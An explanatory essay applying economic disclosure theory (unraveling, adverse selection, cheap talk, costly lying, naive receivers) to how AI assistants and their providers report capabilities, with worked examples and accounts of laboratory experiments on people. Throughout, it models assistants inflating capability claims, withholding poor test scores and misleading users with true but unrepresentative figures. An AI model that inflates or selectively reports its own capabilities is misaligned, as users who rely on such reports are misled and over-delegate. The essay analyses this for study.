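# Do competing AI assistants disclose their capabilities honestly or inflate them?

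## Why sellers who can prove their quality are expected to reveal it

Many companies offer AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks for people who ask in ordinary language. The assistants differ in how well they do any given job. Someone who wants a tenancy agreement checked must decide whether to delegate the task, and to which assistant, or read the agreement herself. She has to decide before she can see how good the assistant's work will be, so she relies on descriptions, such as the test results on a company's website or the assistant's own answer when she asks whether it is good at contracts. Both are capability self-reports, which are statements by an AI system or its provider about how well the system can do a task.

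A provider earns more when a user picks its assistant, which is reason enough to distrust its description of that assistant. But a well-known result in economics predicts that if sellers can prove the quality of their products at little cost, nearly all of them will, including most of those with poor products, because buyers treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the idea to work by Viscusi in 1978 and by Grossman and Hart in 1980. The two standard versions appeared in 1981.

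### Claims that can be checked and claims that cannot

In the theory, a sender knows something and makes a claim about it, and a receiver hears the claim and acts on it. Here the sender is an assistant or its provider, and the receiver is the user.

The outcome then depends on what the sender can say. A verifiable claim can be checked, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the weight of a diamond as an example. The weight can be checked after the sale, as long as the seller guarantees it, and a buyer can ignore any seller who refuses to. The paper's contrasting example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check that claim, mainly because nobody can say what "best" means.

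The doctor's boast is close to cheap talk, meaning claims that a speaker can make freely and a listener cannot check. In *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) formally distinguishes it from verifiable information: in cheap talk the sender can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is, whereas with verifiable information the truth restricts the choice. A provider whose assistant scored 50 on an audited test can publish the 50, say "at least 30", or keep quiet, but it cannot claim a 90, as it could if no one were able to check the score.

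Two more terms describe how things turn out. In a pooling outcome good and bad senders make the same claim, so the claim tells the receiver nothing about which is which. In a separating outcome they make different claims. Cheap talk tends towards pooling when every sender wants the same thing from the receiver. Suppose some phrase did make users more likely to choose an assistant. Every provider would use the phrase, and users would stop paying attention to it. As Wolitzky notes, if the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, no equilibrium of the game conveys any information. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which nobody gains by changing only their own part.)

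Cheap talk conveys more information when the sender and receiver share some interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender then effectively reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Most real claims probably fall somewhere between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the two ends of a continuum.

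### Five assistants with provable scores

In a simple example, five providers each offer one AI assistant. An outside examiner has tested the assistants on contract review, and their scores out of 100 are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each provider has a certificate of its assistant's score, which it can publish or withhold. The user knows the five scores but not which assistant has which, and she values each assistant at the score she expects it to have.

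If no provider publishes its certificate, users expect every assistant to score 50, the average. The providers with 90 and 70 look better if they publish, so they do. That leaves the assistants with 50, 30 and 10, which average 30. The provider with 50 had nothing to gain from publishing at first, but now it gains 20 points, so it publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the provider with 30 also publishes. Only the assistant with 10 is left, and users know its score without seeing a certificate.

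| Scores of the silent assistants | What silence is worth | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody needs to |

Economists call this process unraveling. The rounds are only a way of explaining it, since in the formal models each sender chooses once. In the proof, when a group of senders all send the same message, a receiver who hears it values each of them at the group's average. If their scores differ, the sender with the highest score is above that average and would gain by proving its exact score, so the group cannot keep sending the same message. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, describe this as the more powerful form of the argument because it rules out every outcome in which senders with different scores send the same message. A weaker form shows only that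 full disclosure is one possible outcome.

Nothing here depends on having five scores or on their being equally common. If four fifths of all assistants scored 10 and the other four scores split the remainder equally, silence would start out worth 20, and everyone above 10 would publish at once. The case with a continuous range is just as short. Jiang, in *Communication games between managers and market*, lets values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Silence is worth 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on down. If the process stopped at some cut-off v*, a sender exactly at the cut-off would have to be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, which means

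v* = E[v | v ≤ v*].

The right-hand side is the average of all values up to the cut-off. That average equals the cut-off only when v* is zero.

Vague claims do not help a low-quality seller either. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a careful user should conclude that a provider advertising "over 50 percent on contract review" scores barely over 50.

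Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the result at about the same time and notes that his proof is essentially Grossman's. In his model, which he called a persuasion game, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

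Milgrom had to exclude the possibility that the buyer ignores all reports. In that case the seller has no reason to say anything useful, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom dismisses this outcome as unnatural because it requires the buyer to disregard precise and proven information. That seems fair, but it means the argument holds only if buyers respond to evidence and sellers have it.

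He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favorable few, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. This case may better fit an assistant with results on dozens of tests, since the user does not learn every result but is not misled by the selection.

Disclosure depends less on rivalry between sellers than one might expect. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that under open competition, a good seller whom buyers lump together with bad ones will prove the difference. More surprisingly, he found that a monopolist would disclose too, even to customers who had never bought from it before and never would again. Buyers would expect a monopolist with a better product to prove it, so they would take silence as a sign of lower quality. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs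 nothing, a law against lying is enough, and a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing useful. He warned readers to treat that conclusion with extreme caution once disclosure has a cost.

### What happens when nobody can prove anything

Without the certificates, the same five scores would lead to a much worse outcome, because the better sellers would leave the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using used cars, where a lemon is a bad one. Owners know what their cars are worth but buyers do not, so all cars sell at one price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

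In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, owners offer only the cars they value at p or less. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at only three quarters of p. As a result, no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

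Something similar could happen to the five assistants. Suppose each assistant's running cost per task, in cents, equals its score, and users will pay 1.3 cents for each point of expected score. With all five on offer and no proof available, users expect the average score of 50 and will pay 65 cents. The providers with 90 and 70 would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. The average drops to 30 and the price to 39 cents, so the provider with 50 withdraws. The average then drops to 20 and the price to 26 cents, so the provider with 30 withdraws too, leaving only the assistant that scores 10.

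The averages (50, 30, 20, 10) and the order in which providers move are the same as before, but each provider now leaves the market at the point where it would otherwise have published. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) presents the two results as rough inverses of each other. Bad products lower the price of good ones under adverse selection, while good products lower the price of bad ones under disclosure. Which result occurs depends on whether sellers have a credible way to disclose their quality and how much disclosure costs.

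Good sellers leave the market only if good quality costs more to supply than poor quality. If a strong assistant were as cheap to run as a weak one, its provider would stay and accept the average price. But the provider would have little reason to build a better one, because in Akerlof's analysis the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group whose average it raises. He included such losses in the cost of dishonesty, which covers both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place. He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licenses.

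### Two meanings of "honest"

Whether assistants describe themselves honestly depends on both whether their claims are literally true and whether users end up informed. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. A lie need not deceive anyone, and a sender can deceive without lying.

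The five assistants provide examples of each. Suppose the provider with 10 says nothing and the user takes its assistant to be average. She is wrong by 40 points, though nobody has told her anything false. Suppose instead that every provider adds five points to its score and every user knows it. All five claims are false, but users can recover the true scores by subtracting five. Or suppose all five providers claim a 90 and users have learned to disregard such claims. Four of the claims are lies, but they deceive nobody, and users learn nothing from them.

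Inflation means reporting a higher capability or confidence than the sender believes it has. It is therefore a failure of literal truth, and by itself it does not determine how much a user can learn. A report is informative if a receiver who understands the sender's incentives can still use it to tell better from worse. That standard is more useful for someone choosing an assistant, although literal truth matters much more to users who take claims at face value than to those who correct for incentives.

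### What the argument assumes

In the unraveling outcome, the assistants are honest in both senses, because every published score is true and the user ends up knowing all five scores. This outcome requires five assumptions.

1. Somebody can check the claims. Grossman requires that a third party could do it, which excludes a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". A score on a fixed test, run by an outsider, comes close to meeting the requirement. "Excellent at legal work" does not.

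2. Disclosure is free. This covers the cost of producing the proof and also the cost of getting the receiver to understand it. Grossman concedes that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly, since some sellers will then find that proof is not worth its price.

3. The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence. Milgrom is candid about how strong this is: his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If a provider might simply never have run the test, its silence has an innocent explanation.

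4. The receiver draws the right inference from silence. She need not work through the rounds in the table, but she does have to ask why a provider with a good score would keep it back. A receiver who fails to do so, or who takes claims at face value, is a naive receiver, and Jin and colleagues found many in their laboratory.

5. Every sender wants to look better. This sounds too obvious to state, and for a seller of apples it is. But Ali and colleagues point to a shopper facing a monopolist who sets the price after hearing from her. If she proves how much she values the product, the monopolist charges her exactly that, so she gains nothing by revealing it.

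## When the disclosure argument fails

Each of those five assumptions can fail, and what a user then sees depends on which one does. A single example can show the differences. A provider has an assistant of quality q, the share of some kind of task that it does correctly, and q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The provider knows q and the user does not. She delegates in proportion to the quality she expects, so if she expects q to be 0.6, she hands over 60 percent of her tasks. The provider earns one unit if she hands over everything and proportionally less if she hands over less, so its earnings equal the quality she expects. A user who has learned nothing about q expects 1/2.

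If all five assumptions hold, every provider with a score above zero publishes it. The rest of this section changes one assumption at a time and covers only one provider, although rivals may also expose each other's claims.

### When proof costs something

Suppose that publishing a verified score costs c. The providers that stay silent are those below some threshold t, and their average quality is t/2. A provider exactly at the threshold earns t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it does not, and it must be indifferent between the two:

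t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1, providers with capability below 0.2 stay silent, and users value silent providers at 0.1. A provider at 0.15 could raise its standing by only 0.05 by publishing, which is half the cost of proof. Silence still indicates low capability, and users judge silent providers correctly on average, but they cannot tell them apart. Once the cost of proof, c, reaches 1/2, nobody publishes.

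The idea goes back to Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and to Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a firm loses part of its cash flow by disclosing. Disclosure can cost a firm an examiner's fee, but it can also harm the firm by informing competitors or regulators.

Jovanovic concluded that the market produces too much disclosure. The example suggests why. When c is 0.1, four fifths of providers publish, at an average cost of 0.08 across all providers. Average reliance is still 1/2, as it would be if nobody published, because good providers gain only what poor ones lose. But disclosure also leads a better-informed user to send more of her work to good assistants, a benefit that providers' earnings do not capture. Jovanovic found too much disclosure even where information has this wider value, and recommended subsidizing sales made without disclosure. He warned, however,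 that the result seems to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that full disclosure is possible even when proof is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender reveals. A fixed fee of 0.1 breaks that condition, since a provider whose assistant is worth 0.05 would pay more than that to prove it. If the examiner instead takes a fifth of whatever the provider earns, a provider whose assistant is worth q keeps 0.8q when it publishes. If users valued silence at V, providers with q below 1.25V would stay silent. Their average q would be 0.625V, which is less than V, so users would be overvaluing silence. Only V = 0 is consistent, so every provider publishes despite the fee.

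The same algebra describes Akerlof's used-car market, which Bertomeu and colleagues treat as a special case of their model. An owner who keeps a good car corresponds to a seller who pays for proof, since both give up part of the value to avoid selling at the same price as the rest.

Whether a fee stops the unraveling also depends on how quality is distributed. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a provider at the threshold t gains t/2 by leaving the silent group. That gain shrinks as the threshold falls, so a fixed fee eventually exceeds it. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which very bad outcomes are more common. For any threshold in the lower half of their distribution, the average below it is exactly one unit lower than the threshold. A sender at the threshold therefore gains one unit by disclosing, and a fee of less than one unit never stops the unraveling.

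Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, describe the opposite case. In their model, senders differ in the age of their information, and the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks towards zero as information gets older. If there is no limit on age, any positive cost of certification therefore rules out full disclosure. Only senders with fresh information certify its age, so those with stale information can't be told apart.

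Bertomeu and colleagues show only that full disclosure is possible when disclosure has a positive cost. In some settings partial disclosure is possible too, and their criterion for choosing between outcomes then always selects partial disclosure. A positive cost is therefore weaker evidence of silence than textbooks suggest, but full disclosure is not guaranteed.

The paper's more practical model lets the cost of disclosure vary from sender to sender in a way the audience cannot see. With one known cost, nobody would publish a result below the threshold, but real firms do. In the paper's 19,060 yearly observations of whether company managers forecast their earnings, many of the forecasts fall below what analysts expected. The fitted equation implies that managers issue a forecast about 34 percent of the time when earnings match analysts' expectations, and about 38 percent of the time when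 earnings are one standard deviation better, so good news comes out only slightly more often. The estimated costs vary so widely that about a third of firms would gain from disclosing for its own sake. So even when one AI provider publishes a poor score, others may still be hiding theirs.

### When there may be nothing to publish

In the next case, proof is again free, but a provider has a test result only with probability p. Otherwise it never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. Economists call this an uncertain endowment. In *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, Bertomeu describes the two original models, by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988, as having this setup.

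Two kinds of provider are now silent. A share 1 − p has no evidence, and its average quality is 1/2. A share pt has evidence but falls below the threshold, and its average quality is t/2. Users value silence at the average of the whole group, and the provider at the threshold must be indifferent:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s stands for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

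t = s/(1 + s).

When three quarters of providers have evidence, s is 1/2 and the threshold is one third. Half of all providers then stay silent, and of those, half are hiding a poor score and half have nothing to show.

In this model, some providers hide their evidence even when very few providers lack it. If 99 percent of providers have evidence, the threshold for disclosing it is still 1/11, or about 0.09. Nine tenths of the silent providers are then hiding evidence, and users know this, but the few untested providers raise the value users assign to silent ones enough to make hiding worthwhile. The untested providers lose out, because their assistants are worth 1/2 on average but users value them at about 0.09.

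The model takes p as given, but an AI company chooses which tests to run. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who secretly chooses what to find out. If she can prove anything better than what the receiver already believed, in equilibrium the receiver learns everything she found, even when her claims are only partly verifiable. She can still influence the receiver by choosing to remain ignorant.

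Suppose 30 percent of assistants are competent, and a user delegates if she thinks the chance of competence is at least 50 percent. The provider's best choice is a test that every competent assistant passes, along with three in seven of the others. Sixty percent of assistants then pass, and exactly half of those are competent. If results are fully verifiable, the provider can honestly publish a pass and get the job twice as often as it would with a perfect test. Escudé finds that users do best when only conclusive proof of high quality is credible and every weaker claim is unverifiable. The provider then gains nothing from a test that incompetent assistants can pass, so it runs the thorough one.

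### When users misread silence

Now every provider has free proof, and users know it, but a share n of users thinks nothing of a missing score and assumes average quality. These are naive receivers. The other users correctly value silence at t/2. A provider at the threshold compares its own quality with the average of the two responses:

t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, so t = n/(1 + n).

If half of users are naive, the threshold is one third. If all users are naive, the threshold is one half, and no below-average provider discloses its capabilities.

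The disclosure threshold is one third both when three quarters of providers have evidence and when proof costs 1/6. An observer who sees only that no scores below one third are disclosed cannot tell whether some providers lack evidence or proof is costly. The two cases differ, however, in which assistants stay silent and in what users believe about them.

| Why no score below one third appears | Share of providers silent | True average quality of the silent | What users believe, on average |
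|---|---|---|---|
| Proof costs 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A quarter of providers have no evidence | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half of users take silence as average | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Only naive users, who don't ask why a score is missing, rely too much on assistants with missing scores. Cheaper testing helps when providers don't publish scores because testing is expensive. When users can't tell whether a provider ran a test, it would help to make providers reveal whether they did. Neither measure does much for naive users.

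### When nobody can check the claim

The argument so far assumes that providers cannot lie. Suppose instead that claims are cheap talk, meaning that providers can say anything without proof or penalty, and that every provider wants as much reliance as possible. Even the worst provider will then make whichever claim earns the most reliance. All the claims that providers make must therefore produce the same reliance, which is 1/2, and the user learns nothing from them.

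The argument does not determine which claims providers make, since they could claim anything if nobody is influenced by it. In practice, they would probably all claim the maximum. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that as a small penalty for lying shrinks towards zero, all senders end up claiming the top of the scale.

Cheap talk conveys more if the provider wants only somewhat more reliance than it deserves, perhaps because failed tasks come back to it. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender wants the receiver to act as if quality were higher than it is by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the provider can credibly tell the user whether its quality is below or above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, it would like her to believe 0.4. The lower claim leads her to believe 0.15 and the higher one 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so the provider has no reason to prefer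 either. If b is 0.05, the provider can credibly distinguish up to three ranges of quality, and if b is 1/4 or more, it can't distinguish any.

### When lies have a price

Most false claims probably have some downside for the people who make them. An audit may uncover the claim, faking evidence takes effort, many people dislike lying, and there can be legal penalties.

Suppose that a lie costs the provider k times the square of its size, divided by two, so a provider of quality q that claims m pays k(m − q)²/2. Suppose also that users subtract some fixed amount from every claim. Raising the claim a little then raises reliance by the same amount, while the cost rises at the rate k(m − q). The provider stops where the two rates are equal:

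k(m − q) = 1, so m = q + 1/k.

Every provider inflates its stated quality by 1/k. Users who know k subtract 1/k and recover the true quality, which confirms the guess that they subtract a fixed amount.

If k is 10, a provider of quality 0.5 claims 0.6, but users correctly infer 0.5. The provider incurs a penalty of 0.05 for the lie even though it misleads no one. Telling the truth would still leave it worse off, because users would read a claim of 0.5 as 0.4, and it would lose 0.1 of reliance to avoid a penalty of 0.05.

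Inflation is a constant 1/k only away from the ends of the scale. At the bottom, users recognize the worst provider anyway, so it has no reason to lie and tells the truth. Inflation rises from there. Adapted to this example, the solution in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* implies that a provider claiming m has inflated by (1 − e^(−km))/k. When k is 10, a provider that claims 0.1 has a true capability of about 0.04, and one that claims 0.3 has a true capability of about 0.2. For higher claims, inflation is close to 0.1.

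At the top, providers run out of numbers. One with 0.95 would have to claim 1.05 to set itself apart. Instead, every provider above some cut-off t claims 1, and users value that claim at the group's average, (1 + t)/2. The provider at the cut-off must be indifferent between joining the group and making its own inflated claim:

(1 + t)/2 − k(1 − t)²/2 = t − 1/(2k).

The threshold is roughly t = 1 − 1.62/k when k is large. With k at 10, providers whose capability is above about 0.84 all claim a perfect 1, and users estimate each of them at about 0.92. Users therefore rely too little on an assistant that really is perfect, even though its claim is true.

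*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* proves that some such pooling remains however costly lies are, as long as the scale has a top. How much remains depends on k. In the running example, if k is 1 or less, even the worst provider is willing to claim 1, since the lie costs it at most 1/2 and gains it 1/2. All providers then make the same claim, and the cheap-talk result returns. Senders in the model can also stay silent at no cost, but in the equilibria the paper studies none do, because receivers treat silence as the worst news. An observer should therefore look for crowding at the top of the scale rather than for missing scores, since there may be none.

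Inflated reports are easy to confuse with uninformative ones because both can overstate quality by the same amount on average. Suppose true quality averages 0.5 and claims average 0.6. If each provider adds 0.1 to its true score, users can recover every score by subtracting 0.1. If every provider claims 0.6, users learn nothing from the claims. To tell these cases apart, one has to check whether better assistants make higher claims.

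Users can subtract the inflation only if they know k. If some providers face a k of 5 and inflate by 0.2, while others face a k of 20 and inflate by 0.05, a claim of 0.7 could come from an assistant whose true capability is 0.5 or 0.65. Users who can't tell the two kinds of provider apart will undervalue the assistants from providers that inflate less.

### When some users believe what they hear

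Credulous users, the naive receivers who take claims at face value, can themselves make lies costly. In Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, a sender addresses a crowd in which a share n is credulous and the rest understand its incentives. The sender wants average reliance to be q + b. Those who understand work out q, and the credulous believe the claim m, so the sender chooses m to satisfy

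(1 − n)q + nm = q + b, which gives m = q + b/n.

An assistant exaggerates more when fewer users are credulous. If b is 0.1 and a quarter of users are credulous, an assistant of quality 0.3 claims 0.7. Credulous users believe the claim and rely on the assistant at 0.7, while the others infer its true quality and rely on it at 0.3, so average reliance is 0.4, as the assistant wanted.

With a single user who might be credulous, the sender again inflates by b/n if the scale has no top or bottom, but it no longer gets the reliance it wants, because a credulous user relies on it too much and any other user too little. If the chance that the user is credulous is below one half, the sender would be better off with a user who knew the truth, yet it cannot stop inflating. It inflates even when the user is not credulous, as long as it thinks she might be.

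This mechanism works only because too much reliance hurts the sender. In the running example, a provider always wants users to rely on it more. If there is no penalty for lying, every provider claims 1, which credulous users believe and other users learn nothing from. A provider that loses money when its assistant fails at a task is closer to the model of Kartik and colleagues.

Kartik and colleagues had financial analysts in mind, whose recommendations tend to be too favorable when their bank does business with the company they cover. If all investors saw through this, the bank would have its own reasons to separate research from deal-making, because the conflict would only make its research less believable. When some investors are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may not separate the two on its own. Kartik and colleagues argue that mandatory separation would then protect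 the credulous investors and leave the others unaffected.

### When the truth is hard to put into words

The costly-lie model assumes that a true statement tells the user what she needs to know, but an accurately reported test score may not. For example, an assistant may have scored 80 percent on a contract-review test that happened to suit it, while its provider knows that 60 percent is more realistic for ordinary contracts. The provider would then mislead the user by truthfully reporting 80, and would leave her better informed by falsely reporting a score of 60.

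*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models this with two separate penalties for the sender, one for departing from what the language prescribes, here the test score, and one for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. If only the first penalty, for untruth, applies, the sender reports the score plus a constant β/k, and all of the test's errors reach the user. Here β is how far users raise their estimate for each extra point reported. With a perfect test, β is 1 and the constant is the familiar 1/k. If the test's errors vary as much as quality does, β is 1/2. Inflation then halves, but only because users trust the reports less, and half of their original uncertainty remains. A higher penalty for untruth would reduce inflation further without giving users any more information.

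Adding a penalty for deception to the penalty for untruth gives the sender a reason to correct the test's errors. A higher penalty for deception makes reports more informative but also more inflated, because users respond more strongly to reports they trust. Raising the penalty for untruth instead reduces inflation, but it moves the report back towards the test's flawed score.

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a very high penalty for deception and a moderate one for untruth achieve nearly full information with the least loss to the sender. If the penalty for untruth is too low, inflation becomes extreme, but if it is too high, the sender loses heavily every time it corrects the test. In an extension, penalties aimed at statements that are both untrue and misleading can achieve the same result with almost no loss to the sender.

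These results depend on reports having no upper limit and on senders and receivers following linear rules. If scores stopped at 100 percent, reports would again crowd together at the top. Enforcement is also harder than the model implies, because proving deception requires knowing what the provider believed and what the user concluded, whereas anyone can compare a claim with a published score. Still, the analysis is a good argument against judging a provider's honesty only by whether its numbers match test results.

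### When it is unclear what looks good

The last assumption was that every sender wants to appear at the same end of the scale. For some features of an assistant, users don't agree on which end is better. One user may want an assistant that asks before each step, while another may find that tiresome.

In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a sender who does not know which kind of audience it faces. This uncertainty stops unraveling only if the sender also dislikes risk, because otherwise senders can still be ranked by what they expect to gain from disclosure. Revealing an extreme value is risky, since one kind of audience will love it and the other will hate it. Senders with extreme values therefore stay silent, and those in the middle disclose. The audience understands that silence means an extreme value but cannot tell which one, so its response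 falls in between, which is what a cautious sender wants.

Bond and Zeng cite research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. That fits their prediction, although a famous school may also feel it has nothing to prove. Either way, a highly regarded provider that stays silent may not be hiding a poor result.

The table lists the pattern that each failure predicts when someone can compare providers' claims with the true quality of their assistants.

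| Assumption that fails | What providers do | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | Those with too little to gain stay silent | Low scores are missing, and users value silence correctly |
| Users know that the provider has evidence | Those with poor scores hide among the untested | Low scores are missing, but some silent assistants are good |
| Users treat silence as bad news | Those below a threshold stay silent | Low scores are missing, and users overrate silent assistants |
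| Claims can be checked, and lies cost nothing | All make the same top claim | Claims do not rise with quality |
| Claims can be checked, but lies are costly | Nearly all inflate | Claims are too high but rise with quality, with a cluster at the top |
| Users correct for inflation | Providers exploit those who do not | Credulous users rely too much while others judge correctly |
| A true statement is an accurate one | Providers repeat the test's errors, or correct them if deception is costly | Claims match test scores better than they match performance on users' own tasks |
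| All providers want to look better in the same direction | Those at both extremes stay silent | Scores are missing at the top as well as the bottom |

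## Disclosure experiments with people and with language models

Those signs are hard to detect in a real market, because outsiders rarely know how good a product is when the company stays silent about it. In a laboratory, researchers assign the quality themselves, so they can see what senders hid and how far off receivers' guesses were. Economists have run such experiments with people for decades. In 2026, three computer scientists ran one in which language models, the systems behind AI assistants, acted as both senders and receivers.

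### What people make of silence

Jin and colleagues designed a game that meets every condition for unraveling, except that receivers may not draw the right inference from silence. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender can report the number or say nothing, but cannot report a false one. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, while senders earn more the higher the guess, whatever the number is. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher reports it, and receivers guess 1 when they hear nothing.

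In the 2018 version of the paper, 324 people played 45 rounds each, with a random partner every round. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time and a 1 only 11 percent of the time. Unraveling therefore started with the highest numbers, as theory predicts, but was incomplete for the lowest.

Disclosure stalled because some senders did better by staying silent. Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.25 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 gained by hiding it. Judging by the disclosure rates, silent senders' numbers actually averaged only about 1.7. The average guess would be about 2.25 if two in five receivers took silence to mean a 3, the overall average, and the rest judged it correctly, which fits the pattern for naive receivers.

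When Jin and colleagues asked receivers afterwards how often senders had reported each number, the receivers knew that senders hide bad numbers and almost never report a 1. But they underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. Those who had played without feedback thought that senders reported a 2 about 27 percent of the time, when the true rate was above 40 percent. As a result, they overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2 or a 3. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. In sessions where people switched between the two roles, many who hid their numbers shrewdly as senders were still too trusting as receivers. It seems to be harder to work out what number a silent sender probably has than to decide whether to stay silent.

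The mistake also persisted through several changes to the game. When the stakes were ten times higher, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. With numbers from 1 to 10, their guesses after silence averaged 3.4, while the true average was 2.6. In the 2016 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues also had 34 people play against a computer that reported its number whenever doing so would earn it more, given how other participants had been guessing. Guesses after silence fell by only 0.2, so receivers' doubts about whether human senders play well explain little of the error.

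The result also appears in other games. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann list five experimental papers on unraveling and find that it is generally incomplete in them, because some senders conceal information that is not the worst.

### What feedback changed

Ninety of the 324 participants learned the secret number after every round, even when the sender had withheld it. Their guesses after silence averaged 1.9, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overguessed. In the 2016 version, which has a larger sample of 422 people, receivers with feedback guessed an average of 1.43 in the last five rounds, when the true average was 1.33. Those without feedback had settled between 2 and 2.2, although the true average had dropped to 1.54.

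Toward the end of some sessions, Jin and colleagues showed participants a summary of how often senders had reported and withheld each number. Participants could have worked out the right guess from this summary, but neither guesses nor disclosure rates changed significantly in the next five rounds.

The people who improved did not understand senders any better either. After 45 rounds with feedback, they still underestimated by 18 percentage points how often senders reported a 2. They had only reacted to losses. A receiver who learned that her last guess was too high guessed lower the next time, while learning that a guess was too low had no clear effect.

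Jin and colleagues, who published the study in 2021, concluded that many receivers are too trusting of silence unless they get repeated feedback. They expect voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that customers notice at once, such as the crunchiness of cereal, than for those like the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Users can judge some of an AI assistant's work immediately, such as a summary of a report they have already read. But if an assistant misses a bad clause in a tenancy agreement, the tenant may find out a year later or never, and is unlikely to trace the problem back to a test score that the provider did not publish.

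### Whether rival sellers help

A seller has another reason to disclose when buyers can go elsewhere. Three experiments have tested whether this leaves buyers better off, with conflicting results.

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2021) tested whether competition makes senders disclose more and receivers less naive about what they are not told. Senders did disclose more, though unraveling was still incomplete, and Sheth concluded that receivers were better off. In a doctoral thesis on the same questions, Sheth found that competition between senders affected the overall amount of disclosure, but letting receivers communicate or presenting the game as a choice about restaurant hygiene ratings did not.

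*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) also found that competition increased disclosure but made buyers more naive, and that the two effects offset each other. *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang, 2018) contains an earlier, detailed account of the experiment. Each seller has a good worth between 200 and 1,000 points and ten pieces of evidence about its value. Each piece is a number that is right on average but typically off by about 100 points. The seller decides which pieces to show and cannot alter them. The buyer then bids, and does best by bidding what she thinks the good is worth. In the monopoly version, one buyer faces one seller. In the competitive version, each of four buyers looks at the evidence from four sellers and picks one seller's good to bid on.

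Sellers mostly showed their most flattering evidence, so a sensible buyer should bid less than the average of the numbers she sees. The table gives averages, and every row except the first is in points.

| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| How far the evidence shown overstates the value | 75 | 46 |
| How much buyers subtract | 67 | 14 |
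| How far bids exceed the value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's earnings per round | 40.5 | 42.7 |

Buyers facing one seller subtracted nearly the right amount. With four sellers, the evidence still overstated the value, but buyers almost stopped correcting for it. (The sellers they picked overstated by about 39 points, slightly less than the average seller, which is why 14 and 25 do not add up to 46.)

Buyers rewarded openness, choosing sellers who had shown an average of 1.4 more pieces of evidence than the others. They also favored sellers with higher numbers, but this gained them nothing because the experiment drew the price at random from within 200 points of the good's true value. A more valuable good was therefore no better a bargain than a less valuable one.

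That pricing rule limits what we can learn from the experiment about buyers' welfare. A buyer who always bid the exact value would earn 50 points per round on average. One who always bid 25 points too much would earn only 0.8 points less, or slightly more than one euro cent at the experiment's exchange rate. So buyers had little reason to notice that they were overbidding. They also could not benefit from finding a better product, which is what users mainly hope to do when they choose among AI assistants.

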